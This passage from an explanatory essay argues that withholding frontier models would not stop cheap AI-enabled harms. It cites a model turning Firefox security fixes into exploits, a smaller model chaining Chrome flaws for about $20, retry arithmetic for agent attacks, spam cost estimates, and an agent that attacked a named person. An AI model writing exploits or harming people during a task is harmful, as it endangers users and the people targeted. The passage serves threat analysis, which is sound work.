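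Some serious attacks no longer need the best model, so a laboratory that withheld its next model would not prevent them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Kumari describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known Chrome flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. Software companies can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

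Cheap agents can also make up for some lack of skill by trying again. GLM-5.3's 50 successes in 410 attempts are a success rate of about 12%. If every attempt were independent, ten attempts would give

1 − (360/410)¹⁰ ≈ 73%

chance of at least one success. The real chance would be lower for many targets, because a flaw that defeats the model once will often defeat it every time. Repetition also works only if failing is harmless to the attacker. Someone probing a downloaded copy of a browser can fail all night without anybody noticing, whereas someone probing a bank may get blocked after a few tries.

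Other harms need hardly any skill. Suppose an operator has Errand, the imaginary agent from Lisbon, send 10,000 unwanted emails and uses 5,000 tokens on each. Those 50 million tokens would cost about 60 cents at the average rate in AISI's run with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Emails might cost more, because suppliers charge extra for text a model writes, but even at a hundred times the rate the bill would be about $60. Fake accounts, abusive articles and floods of poor code submissions are similarly cheap.

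The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh belongs in this group. Its operator used models available in February 2026, and open-weight models have since roughly caught up with the best models of that time. If every laboratory stopped work tomorrow, somebody could still set up a similar agent with a downloaded model, a GitHub account and a blog.
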